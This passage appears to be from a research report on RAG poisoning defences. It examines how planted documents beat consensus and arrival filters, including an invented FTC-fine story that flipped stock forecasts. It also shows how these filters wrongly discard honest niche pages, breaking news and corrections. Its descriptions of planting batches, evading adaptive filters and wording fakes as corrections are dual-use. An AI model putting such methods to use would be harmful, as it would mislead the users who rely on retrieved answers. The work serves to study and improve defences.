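When each page is more likely to be wrong than right, adding independent pages makes the majority less likely to be right. With 99 independent pages that each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time. A few copies can also remove the benefit of having more pages. If five of nine pages are copies of the same source, they always form a majority, so the four independent pages don't affect the result.

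Whether most pages that answer a question are right depends on the question. For stable, widely documented facts they probably are, so a majority vote makes sense. But immediately after Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, every existing page that named him as chief executive was out of date. These errors were also not independent, because the same event caused them all.

A vote does not require the two-answer premise. If errors are scattered among many possible wrong answers, the right answer can win with much less than half of the votes. Ten people who misremember a date, for example, will probably suggest several different years. Errors do not scatter this way when they come from superseded documents, which all give the same old answer, or from planted documents written for the same question.

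### Pages that copy one another

Publishers other than newspapers also copy text. Shops reuse manufacturers' descriptions, and many sites repeat Wikipedia. The copied text may be accurate, but each copy counts as another vote in a consensus test without adding evidence.

Researchers who combine databases faced this problem long before RAG existed. Their methods, known as truth discovery, estimate which of several conflicting values is correct and how reliable each source is. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources had copied a third, and a simple vote gave the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

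They detected copying mainly through shared mistakes. Two careful sources will often agree on correct facts without any contact, but they will rarely make the same mistake, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, each fact has ten possible wrong values, and a copier takes 80% of its values from the other source. Two independent sources then give the same correct value 64% of the time, compared with 77% for a copier and its original, so a shared correct value raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 1.2. Independent sources give the same wrong value 0.4% of the time, compared with 16% for a copier and its original, so each shared mistake raises the odds by a factor of about 40.

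The method then reduces the weight of sources that have probably copied. If it assigns a probability of 1 to copying among nine sources, at that 80% rate, the first counts as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on, for a total of about 1.25 votes. Two independent sources with the correct answer would outvote them.

Applying this to a retrieved set is harder because one question gives only one answer per page, far too little to show a pattern of shared mistakes. An operator would have to compare websites across many facts in advance. The method alternates between estimating which values are wrong and estimating which sources copied, and a page from an obscure site may share too few facts with other sites for either estimate to be reliable. Outdated facts cause further trouble because many sources can share an old value without copying. Dong and colleagues extended their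 model to facts that change over time in a companion paper the same year.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a rule that can choose an informed minority's answer over the majority's. They asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer it. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

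One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answered yes expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who knew the right answer expected many others to get it wrong. As a result, "no" received more votes than predicted, and the rule chose it. Across 490 questions in several subjects, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

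Some web pages contain something close to a prediction of what other pages say. The early report about Murati would also have mentioned that Altman had just lost the job, which explains why other pages name him. None of the older pages could have mentioned Murati as his replacement. A filter could treat this difference as a sign that the report's author knew the majority answer and had a reason to reject it. No such filter is an established part of RAG defences, and attackers could exploit one by wording planted documents as corrections. The rule was also designed for people who answer honestly, which can't be assumed when attackers can add documents to the collection.

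### When agreement stops favouring honest pages

When an attacker plants several texts for one question, those texts are somewhat like copies of each other. Mohanty and colleagues measured how this affects a consensus test. The second layer of their defence gives each document a consistency score, the share of its words that also appear in the other retrieved documents.

Planted documents overtook honest ones at the limits given earlier, which were shares of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.56 on the three collections instead of the expected half. In a set of five, two planted documents were enough on the first two collections, and three were needed on the third. Mohanty and colleagues had counted documents when they should have counted words. Texts written to support the same false claim share much of their vocabulary, so their words can dominate the pool even when they are a minority of the documents.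 The limit was higher on the third collection, probably because its pages are short web snippets that share many stock phrases, so the honest ones resemble one another too. Mohanty and colleagues tried to predict the limit from how similar the texts were, but the formula failed on the third collection and they withdrew it.

The overall trust score is 35% consistency, 45% whether the source is on an approved list, and 20% relevance to the question. The filter keeps documents that score at least 0.35. A document from an approved source gets 0.45 for that alone, so the filter never removes it at this stage. A document from an unknown source starts with 0.225, so if its relevance score is zero, at least 36% of its words must appear in the other documents. Honest pages averaged 52% to 66% on this measure when nothing was planted, but a manual full of part numbers could fall short. In the tests,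 the planted documents were also labeled as untrusted, which Mohanty and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

The third layer gives the remaining documents to three language models from different companies. If at least two agree, the system accepts their answer. If not, it discards the one-third of documents with the lowest trust scores, searches again and takes one more vote. Mohanty and colleagues argue that this step throws out the honest minority once planted documents have the higher trust scores, but their own counts fit that explanation poorly. When they varied the planted share on one collection, the step discarded an honest document on 6 of 100 questions with one planted document in five, on 1 with two planted, and on none with three or more. It discarded honest documents most often when nothing was planted, on 11 of 100 questions, because the three models had worded the same fact differently.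 The reversal in the consistency scores is well supported, but how much it contributed to the wrong answers is less clear.

The same experiment shows why agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right:

| Planted documents out of five | Agreement between models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 81% |
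| 5 | 0.96 | 99% |

Mohanty and colleagues describe agreement as "anti-correlated" with correctness, which overstates the result. Across the six rows, agreement is slightly higher on average where the attack fails. But it is almost the same when every document is honest as when every document is planted, so an operator who sees high agreement cannot tell which is the case. On several questions, Anthropic's Claude answered correctly or pointed out that the documents contradicted one another, but the two smaller models outvoted it.

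The models came from different companies, but they all read the same documents, so their errors were not independent. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that RobustRAG's approach of reading each document separately is better founded. This approach stops a planted page from affecting how the model reads an honest one, but it cannot make the pages independent of each other. Nine reprints of a mistaken news agency story would still produce nine votes for the same mistake.

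## Rare documents: niche pages and facts few sources record

Whether the boiler manual reaches the model has so far depended on which filter the operator chose. Pathak and Sharma (2026) argue in *Coverage Is Not Containment* that no filter in one whole class can keep every honest page on an obscure subject and still remove the planted ones.

### Checking documents on arrival

Pathak and Sharma study filters that run when a document enters the collection. They start with a filter that uses 5,570 sample questions. It counts how many of those questions would return the new document in their top ten results, and rejects the document if the count exceeds a threshold set at a 1% false removal rate. The filter catches pages that match many unrelated questions, but an obscure page passes easily because few of the sample questions are about its subject.

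A small batch of planted documents aimed at a single question passes for the same reason. In tests on a collection of 100,000 documents, batches of ten got through and filled all ten places in the retrieved set, and the model then gave the planted answer to 88% of the attacked questions.

Pathak and Sharma therefore added two tests for documents that arrive together. One measures how similar the documents are to one another, and the other measures how many sample questions they share. Honest uploads can fail both. For example, a manufacturer that adds its manuals for a discontinued range of boilers uploads a group of similar documents on a subject that few sample questions cover. For this reason, Pathak and Sharma set the thresholds using bulk uploads of real documents on a single topic.

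With all three tests running, an attacker who adapted to them still held an average of 4.5 of the ten places. Tightening the thresholds made no difference at any false removal rate up to 10%. The attack failed only when the filter flagged any overlap in sample questions, which also flagged every honest topic upload.

### Why the thresholds could not be fixed

Their Proposition 1 offers an explanation. It has three premises:

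- The filter sees only the embeddings of the documents that arrived together, plus the sample questions.
- The planted and honest batches contain the same number of documents.
- The filter's decision depends on nothing else, except possibly chance.

Under these premises, the filter receives each batch as a pattern of numbers, and a filtering rule is a choice of which patterns to remove. If planted and honest batches produce every pattern equally often, any rule will remove both kinds at the same rate, regardless of its threshold or training.

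In practice the two kinds will rarely match exactly, so the proposition sets a limit on the difference:

removal rate of planted batches − removal rate of honest batches ≤ TV

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that any set of patterns has between the two kinds of batch. It is 0 when every pattern is equally likely in both kinds and 1 when the two kinds never produce the same pattern.

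Suppose a filter measures only whether the documents in a batch have low, medium or high similarity to one another. Among planted batches, 20% have low similarity, 50% medium and 30% high, while the figures for honest niche batches are 30%, 50% and 20%. Removing every high-similarity batch catches 30% of the planted ones and loses 20% of the honest ones. No rule can widen that 10-point gap, because the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.1. If the operator accepts losing only 1% of the honest batches, the best option is to remove one high-similarity batch in twenty at random, which catches 1.5% of the planted ones.

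The proof follows almost directly from the definition of TV, so it is short and hard to dispute. But it doesn't establish how similar planted and honest batches are, which has to be measured.

### Which honest uploads look like an attack

To measure how well an arrival filter could tell planted batches from honest ones, Pathak and Sharma trained a classifier on thousands of both. They gave it every feature that such a filter could calculate, including the similarity within a batch, its spread and its position relative to the sample questions. The classifier's score depended on which honest uploads they used for comparison. A score of 1 means it always ranked planted batches as more suspicious than honest ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

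| Honest batches in the comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Established content already in the collection | 1.00 |
| Niche topics, including those the sample questions covered least | 1.00 |
| Uploads placed in the same region as the planted batches | 0.46 |

The classifier was then set to a 1% false removal rate on a stream of honest documents that included some uploads from the same region. At that setting, it caught 4.2% of the planted batches and flagged 3.8% of the honest uploads from that region, nearly four times the rate for honest uploads overall.

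How well the 4.2% figure applies to real collections depends on whether those honest uploads are realistic. Pathak and Sharma constructed them by taking batches of closely related real documents and placing them in the thinly covered region that the attack also occupies. They write that a legitimate uploader of niche content would produce exactly such batches, but they do not show that anyone has. The classifier perfectly separated all the ordinary niche topics from the attack, so a real collection of boiler manuals may be safer from this kind of filter than the constructed uploads were.

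However, Pathak and Sharma examined which features the classifier relied on and found that its perfect scores came entirely from location. It had learned to flag a region of the collection and could not tell which documents there were attacks. It would therefore flag an honest upload in that region just as it would a planted one, and documents on new or obscure subjects are the most likely to land where coverage is thin.

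Pathak and Sharma also go too far in claiming that the classifier's failure answers the objection that a smarter test might succeed. Its failure does not prove that the two kinds of batch are the same, because another classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

A filter could also test a document's wording, which the filters in the proposition do not. Pathak and Sharma tried to detect improbable wording using perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. The planted documents had a median perplexity of 33, compared with 41 for honest documents, so the test flagged none of the planted documents. A service manual full of part numbers would probably have a higher perplexity than either.

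### Watching which questions people ask

Most of the filters in earlier sections run after a question arrives, so they can use the question and the whole retrieved set. Kumar and Sahaym point out that the limit in Proposition 1 therefore doesn't apply to them. But the reasoning behind the proposition still applies to whatever information a filter has. Suppose a planted page about a fault code and a genuine one both match the question, read like ordinary technical prose and don't contradict the other pages. A filter that checks only these properties will treat the two pages alike.

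Telling honest rare documents from planted ones requires information from outside the documents. An operator might check a page's publisher, for instance against an approved list, or look for independent evidence for the answer. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that uses the record of what people have been asking. It measures how much of a retrieved set arrived recently and how many different questions retrieve the same group of new documents. An honest upload on a new subject should be retrieved by questions from various people, whereas a planted group is usually retrieved only by the question it was written for.

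Pathak and Sharma tested the detector on 300 attacked questions and 300 honest recent uploads. At a 1% false removal rate, it caught every attack. It also left alone the 714 ordinary questions that had retrieved honest new content. They warn that the signal weakens when the attacked subject has real demand, and that attackers could adapt to it.

The paper does not discuss honest documents that almost nobody asks about. A single scanned manual would probably escape the detector, because it would take only one of the ten retrieved places. But if a manufacturer uploads a dozen old manuals in one week, and only one owner with a broken boiler asks about them that month, most of the documents retrieved for that question will be recent uploads that no other question retrieves. This is the pattern the detector looks for. The honest uploads in the test attracted a little over two questions each on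 average, so the test provides little evidence about uploads with a single reader. The risk passes once the manuals no longer count as recent.

### Checking documents against the model's memory

TrustRAG's second stage uses what the language model learned in training as another source of information, from outside the retrieved set. Kumar and Sahaym found that the clustering stage before it removed 24% of honest documents. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which proposes a rival filter, also reports that TrustRAG misclassified many benign texts as planted.

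In the second stage, the model first writes a passage about the question from memory. It then compares this passage with the remaining documents, groups the information that agrees, and discards whatever seems irrelevant or malicious. Finally, it compares the answer from memory with the answer from the documents and chooses the one it judges more reliable. Zhou and colleagues justify this by arguing that the model's memory reflects a consensus across its very large training data.

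On the paper's test questions, the full system's clean accuracy was at least as high as without the filter in all nine combinations of three models and three collections, and higher in six. Even when every retrieved document was planted, the system with Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the questions on one collection correctly. Those answers must have come almost entirely from the model's memory.

But the models could answer unusually many of these questions from memory. With no documents, the three models answered 70% to 80% of the questions correctly on two of the collections, and 38% to 64% on the third. People often use RAG for questions a model cannot answer alone, such as those about a company's own files. If the model has never come across the boiler's fault code, the passage it writes from memory may be a plausible guess. The manual then contradicts the guess, and none of the nine general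 pages supports the manual. The model may still trust the manual, but otherwise it will answer with the guess.

### Why memory is weakest on rare facts

Researchers had documented that models recall rare facts poorly before anyone built filters that rely on that recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites two studies from 2023. One found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and the other found that retrieval succeeded on less popular facts where memory failed. A survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), explains that this happens partly because models often need disproportionately more training data to learn a rare fact than a common one.

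The latest models have stored many of these facts but still have trouble producing them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. They counted it as recalled if the model could also answer questions about it, in two wordings and from both directions. They compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. These are their results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, where recall is a share of stored facts:

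| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without reasoning first | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with reasoning first | about 83% | about 96% |

Reasoning before answering narrows the gap, so a memory filter built on a current reasoning model should lose fewer rare documents than TrustRAG did with older models. But the gap does not close, and Wikipedia is an easy case because its facts are what Calderon and colleagues describe as relatively prominent. A fault code for a discontinued boiler is unlikely to appear there.

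Models can also remember only some of the correct answers to a question. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known facts with more than one verified answer. The three strongest models gave at least one verified answer to about 97% to 98% of the questions. Giving all the verified answers was much harder, and the best open-weight model did so for 52% of the questions. These gaps are a problem for a filter. If the model recalls one verified answer and a retrieved page gives another, the page appears to conflict with the model's memory even though both are correct.

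*Anchored Decoding* (2026) found a related effect outside RAG. Its method is meant to reduce copyright risk by keeping a large model's output close to that of a much smaller, trusted model. Relaxing this constraint improved the accuracy of generated biographies quickly for frequently mentioned people and more slowly for rarely mentioned ones. The paper concludes that the method may suppress correct but uncommon facts, because the small model is less likely to have learned them. Part of the remaining accuracy gap arose because the large model was also unreliable about obscure people.

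Another option is to show the model a document and ask whether it is false, without asking for its own answer first. This is easier in that models often recognise answers they cannot produce. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, gave models false passages and asked whether they were misinformation. The models caught fewer when they did not know the underlying fact. On simple factual errors, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 91% to 88%, and Llama 3 70B's from 75% to 65%. The models still caught many of these passages, which Peng and colleagues attribute to inconsistencies in the text. But they tested only false passages, so the results do not show how often a model would reject a true one.

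### Uneven rejection by genre

For a genuine page on an obscure subject, the error that matters is being judged fake. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured this error for two kinds of journalism. Lai gave four models 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories from the same collection and asked whether each was real or fake. The models had only the article's text, without search results or information about its source.

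DeepSeek-V3.2 misclassified 17.5% of the real entertainment stories as fake, compared with 7.4% of the real hard-news stories. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9% and 12.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors of this kind and showed no significant difference between the genres. An operator who used one of the first two models as a filter would discard real entertainment stories at about twice the rate of real hard news, and the overall error rate would not show this difference.

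Writing style does not seem to explain the difference. Lai had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten as hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 called five of them fake before the rewriting and five afterwards, though not all the same ones. GPT-5.2 called 11 fake before and 16 afterwards.

Entertainment news is not rare, but some of the models' reasons would also apply to rare documents. Lai examined 85 of the errors and the models' explanations for them. In 35, the model treated a claim about someone's private life as impossible to verify. Many claims on obscure pages are equally hard to verify from the text alone, because few other sources record them. A model that treats a lack of confirmation as evidence of falsehood will reject those pages for being rare. Lai calls this part of the analysis exploratory, and about a third of the errors fit neither pattern she looked for.

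The judgements were also unstable. When Lai asked DeepSeek-V3.2 the same question again about the 249 entertainment stories it had called fake, it called 94 of them real, although she had set it to vary its answers as little as possible. Telling the model that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news corrected half of the remaining errors without measurably reducing its ability to spot fake stories. In a small trial with GPT-5.2, the same instruction corrected 3 of 33 errors and introduced 7 new ones. An operator would therefore have to test each model on genuine documents of the kind the collection holds.

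### Earlier cases in other fields

Filters meant to remove bad text can also remove honest text from particular groups. Before RAG became common, researchers found this problem in filters used to clean web text for training language models, which were not designed to find planted text. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a large collection of web text that Google had filtered, and found that its list of banned words had disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. The following year, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues tested a quality filter modelled on the one OpenAI had used for GPT-3. When they ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, it favoured those from larger schools in wealthier and more urban areas.

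Federated learning is a closer comparison, because its filters do guard against attackers. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains the model on its own records and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server, which averages the updates. One faulty or malicious participant can greatly distort the average, so researchers developed rules that discount outliers. Krum, published in 2017, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. Other rules take a median, and one uses the geometric median, from which RAGSentinel also measures its distances.

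Researchers have usually tested these rules on 20 to 100 simulated participants. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested them on medical data from real groups of four to six hospitals or regions, whose patients differed. Even without an attacker, most of the rules reduced the influence of whichever participant sent the most unusual updates.

In the heart disease data, that was a Swiss hospital with 30 patients, and the geometric median gave it 66% of an equal share of influence. In the skin image data, it was the largest centre, which held 53% of the images, and its influence fell to 43% of an equal share. The shared skin model's accuracy, averaged across lesion types, fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. Krum never selected the largest centre's update, and accuracy with Krum was 23.2%.

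Accuracy did not always fall. On the heart data, taking a median slightly improved average accuracy, and so did a rule that shortens unusual updates without discarding them. On the skin data, that second rule lost almost no accuracy. Most filters for retrieved documents are harsher, because they either keep a document or remove it. The comparison is also imperfect because training takes many rounds. A hospital that a rule discounts in one round can still contribute in the next, while a document removed from a retrieved set cannot affect that answer.

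Theorists of federated learning have reached conclusions similar to Pathak and Sharma's. Malkani cites earlier proofs that when honest participants differ from one another, robust rules work only if far fewer than half of all participants are malicious. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that malicious updates become harder to distinguish from honest ones as honest participants become less alike.

Later methods try to reduce the harm to unusual participants. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, argue that a single shared model cannot fit participants whose data differ, so in their method each participant trains its own final layer and shares only the rest of the model. *FUSE* (2026) filters out malicious updates and gives extra weight in training to participants the shared model serves badly. Its experiments separately test whether the filter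 keeps those participants.

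## New documents: breaking news, corrections and superseded facts

A language model may recall a rare fact badly, but it has no memory of events after its training. A filter that checks documents against the model's memory can therefore only compare a first report with the old fact it replaces. On the evening OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive, the early report naming Murati to the post would have contradicted the model's memory that Altman held it.

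A model's memory can also be out of date on changes that are no longer news. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) asked 12 language models about medical recommendations that had changed. On 33 changes that were years old when the open models came out, the models answered 88% to 100% of the questions correctly without any documents. On 87 recent changes, they answered 61% to 90% correctly. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the recent questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

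### Judging news that the model cannot check

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how much genuine news a defence removes along with invented news. They studied systems that search recent articles to make forecasts, such as whether a share price will rise or fall over the next five days. In June 2026, one such system forecast that Disney's shares would rise by 1.4%. When its search also returned an invented story about a $2.5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission, it forecast a fall of 2.4%. Regulators do fine large companies, and nothing in the model's training could show whether this fine was real.

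For the stock questions, Zhang and Stadie collected real financial news from four two-week periods between February and July 2026. They split the articles into 220-word passages and froze each archive so that every test used the same news. They also questioned each model on 20 dated events from 2026 without letting it search, and every model answered "unknown" every time.

The first defence was a filter that used the forecasting model as the judge. The system retrieved five passages per question, and the model classified each one separately as fabricated or not, given the current date. It had no search tool, and the prompt told it to judge the content and to expect recent dates. The system dropped every passage classified as fabricated and made its forecast from the rest.

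In tests with three models and 100 stock questions, the filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and 34% of the genuine passages. In a further test, Zhang and Stadie added genuine articles the search had missed, published in the same two weeks, to the retrieved set. The filter removed 47% of them.

The loss depended heavily on which model was judging. In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie showed four models the same 975 passages, of which one in five was invented:

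| Judge | Invented articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

The judge that kept the most genuine news was also the only one that missed invented articles.

Zhang and Stadie explain the losses by noting that a model cannot verify events that happened after its training ended, so it has no way to check which new stories are true. This explains why judges reject genuine news, but not why the filter removed invented articles almost three times as often. The judges must have relied on something in the text, and Zhang and Stadie suspect it was style. Language models wrote all the invented articles, and a detector of machine-written text placed about a third of the stock articles outside the range of genuine news. A false story by an experienced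 journalist might pass more easily, while the filter would still remove genuine stories.

The models also did much better when they could compare passages: when Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five was invented, they picked the right one 94% of the time. A filter in real use never has that information, so the model has to decide how suspicious a passage must be before it counts as fabricated, and most of these models set that threshold low.

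### Changed decisions on days without an attack

The second defence adapted RobustRAG, which keeps one planted page from affecting how the model reads the others. Zhang and Stadie divided the archive into eight parts, ran the forecast eight times, searching a different part each time, and reported the median. A single invented article is in only one part, so it can change only one forecast. If seven runs predict a rise of about 0.2% and the eighth predicts a fall of 3%, the median is still about 0.2%.

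The same holds when the eighth run is the only one that has read a true report. In the tests, splitting the archive reduced the system's response to a genuine new article by about a third. Real events usually produce several articles, which land in different parts of the archive, and this may have limited the loss. In the first hour after an event, however, there may be only one article.

Both defences worked against a single invented article. Without a defence, the article reversed 74% to 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way. It reversed 23% with the filter and 14% with the split archive. Attackers who adapted to either defence could get past it, and a larger attack also weakened the two defences combined.

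Zhang and Stadie turned each forecast into a decision: up, down, or no call if the predicted move was too small to act on. To measure the defence's side effects, they compared decisions with and without it when nobody had planted any documents. Some decisions change whenever a model runs twice, so they also ran the undefended systems a second time.

| Defence | Decisions changed by the defence | Decisions changed by a plain re-run | Difference |
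|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 27% | 18% | 9 points |
| Split archive | 21% | 9% | 12 points |
| Both together | 29% | 9% | 20 points |

The test of the filter and the split archive together used a somewhat different set of questions, on which the split archive alone changed 25% of decisions. On questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, the filter changed 14% of decisions and the split archive changed 23%. There was no comparison re-run on the ForecastBench questions, so it is unclear how much of the 14% was due to chance.

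Many of the changes were towards making no call. Only 37% of the confident forecasts stayed confident and in the same direction with the filter on. With both defences, the share of questions on which the system made no call rose from 62% to 76%, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it checked. Each forecast also required running a language model 48 times instead of once.

Zhang and Stadie found no measurable fall in accuracy under either defence, but accuracy was a poor measure of the loss here. Without a defence or an attack, the systems answered the questions about stock direction correctly 48% of the time. That is about chance, so their forecasts could not get much worse when a filter removed half of the fresh news. A system that answers factual questions about the same events would be at greater risk of losing accuracy, because a removed article might be the only one that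 contains the answer.

Zhang and Stadie tested their defences on frozen archives of a few thousand passages, not on the live web, and did not test a list of approved sources or a judge that could search for other coverage. Only an operator who controls the archive can split it, so a company whose system searches the open web could use only the filter. Their proposed remedies include giving less weight to events with a single source and requiring several independent sources. Either would catch many invented stories, but every event has a first report, and an exclusive may have no second source for days. Zhang and Stadie note that nobody has measured how much genuine news a requirement for several sources would discard.

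### Corrections and planted updates

A correction is harder to protect than other news because it contradicts documents that people had good reason to trust. In June 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. That day, one new ruling and a few news stories contradicted forty years of textbooks, court opinions and legal guides. A page announcing the change named the old rule, described the event that ended it and cited an authority for the new one.

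Planted documents can take the same form as genuine corrections. Those in Lu and colleagues' work and in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* present the true answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. A filter that treats announcements of change as suspicious therefore blocks genuine corrections along with the attacks, while one that doesn't lets both through. Pathak and Sharma's limit on upload filters also applies here.

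How suspicious a filter should be of a claimed change depends on the kind of fact. A person's place of birth doesn't change, so a page that gives a new one is either correcting an old mistake or introducing a new one, and such old mistakes are rare for well-known people. Chief executives, laws, prices and software commands change often. A filter that treats every claimed change as equally suspicious will protect fixed facts but block true updates to changing ones. When changes follow a timetable, an operator can reduce this problem, for example by accepting a new official figure only in an approved period, but dismissals and court rulings don't follow one.

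### Documents that used to be right

Keeping old documents is not safe either. Nobody planted a superseded document, and it passes most of the tests described so far because it reads like the other pages, agrees with many of them and matches what the model learned in training.

Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 cases in which official sources had reversed an earlier position: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Such reversals include the end of *Chevron* deference and the withdrawal of routine beta-blockers for some patients after a heart attack. For each case they wrote a question and two short documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and one the old answer.

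The test counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any document, then gave the model an outdated document. On the medical questions, when the prompt had no instruction beyond the question, the document overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5 7B. When the prompt told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. RAG systems usually tell the model to answer from the retrieved texts, so the higher figures may be closer to ordinary use.

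Larger models did not reliably resist outdated documents. With the instruction in place, the outdated document overturned 91% of Llama 3.1 70B's correct medical answers, but only 17% of its correct answers about software. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5 answered almost every medical question correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers. In the medical tests of six open models, the up-to-date documents made no correct answers wrong and corrected 97% to 100% of the wrong ones.

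The models followed whichever document they received, largely regardless of its age. So if a filter removes the correction and keeps the superseded page, the model will often repeat the outdated information, even when it would have answered correctly with no documents.

The documents in these tests were much simpler than real ones. The plainest version contained only a year and a single recommendation. A real guideline gives reasons, which could make an outdated page more persuasive, and may carry a notice that a later edition has replaced it, which could make the page easier to recognise as outdated. Each test supplied one document at a time, so the results do not show what a model does when it receives old and new pages together.

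### Dates and validity limits

An obvious remedy is to show the model when a document was written. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources state when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document in two prompts that differed only in the date of the question. In the first prompt, the document was still valid on that date, and in the second, it had been superseded. A model that used the dates properly would give the old answer to the first prompt and the current answer to the second.

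Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B made this switch in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7. Ahmed and colleagues then added either a sentence or a small table stating when the old recommendation stopped applying. Qwen made all 50 switches with either format, while Llama made 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table.

The smaller models improved much less. Ahmed and colleagues measured the gap between how often a model gave the old answer while it was valid and how often it gave that answer after it had lapsed. A perfect score is 100 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap grew from 4 points with dates alone to about 30 with explicit limits. For Qwen2.5 7B, it grew from 6 points to 18 with the sentence and 42 with the table.

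An old document rarely shows when it stopped being current. A guideline published in 2015 contains no notice that a 2023 edition will replace it. That information is in the newer edition, or in a catalogue that records which edition replaced which. If a filter removes the newer document because it disagrees with the others, the system may lose both the current answer and the evidence that the old one is out of date.

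The models could also judge whether a document is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues showed two small models the old and new recommendations from the 87 medical cases, one at a time and with dates, and asked them to label each one current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. A filter that removed everything labelled superseded would have discarded 45% of the current recommendations.

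Qwen2.5 7B would have made a better filter. It labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations current, but only 10 of the outdated ones, and called most of the other outdated ones uncertain. A filter that kept only documents labelled current would therefore have removed nearly all the outdated recommendations and only one current one. But every outdated recommendation in the test was older than its replacement, so the model could have succeeded by favouring newer documents. The test contained nothing like the boiler manual, which is twenty years old and still correct.

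Recognising a problem with a document did not stop the models from following it. Llama labelled all 53 outdated recommendations as superseded for the questions it had answered correctly without documents. When a separate prompt told it to follow the same recommendations, it gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 of those questions.

### Ranking by date

A system can also use dates before the model reads anything, by moving recent documents up the search results. Ahmed and colleagues tested a rule that rescored the top four search results:

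score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the document states that it replaces another

Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the document. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest.

Suppose a collection covers 2000 to 2026, and a question retrieves a guideline from 2018 and its replacement from 2024. Their recency values are 0.69 and 0.92, which gives the newer one an advantage of 0.115 after multiplying by 0.5. The old guideline still ranks higher if its similarity is more than 0.23 greater, or more than 0.43 greater if the new one states that it replaces the old. The rule therefore favours new documents, but older ones can still be retrieved.

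The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, the rule reduced wrong or unclear answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in all four combinations of two models and two subjects, but 53% to 61% of answers still failed. Without dates, three combinations improved by 1 to 4 points and one became slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the rule never selected the current document in any subject, which was worse than a search that ignored dates.

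The rule would do little for breaking news, because it counts in whole years. A profile of Altman from January 2023 and the report of his dismissal that November have the same recency. Finer dates would fix this, but they would also favour newly planted documents. An operator can rely on dates more safely in a private collection, where a system records when each file arrived, than on the web, where publishers date their own pages.

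### Nine pages and one update a week

A majority vote delays every change to a fact. Suppose a question always retrieves the same nine pages, all of which were right until the fact changed, and the publishers then correct one page a week. Nobody has planted anything, but a consensus test that keeps only the pages supporting the majority answer discards the corrected pages for the first four weeks. The new answer passes in the fifth week, when five of the nine pages give it.

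| Week | Pages with the new fact | Pages with the old fact | Answer the test favours | Pages it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | Old | 1 correct |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | Old | 2 correct |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | Old | 3 correct |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | Old | 4 correct |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | New | 4 outdated |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | New | 3 outdated |

The system retrieves pages with the new fact from week one, but the old answer wins the vote for the first four weeks, and the test removes more correct pages each week. The vote first favours the new fact in week five.

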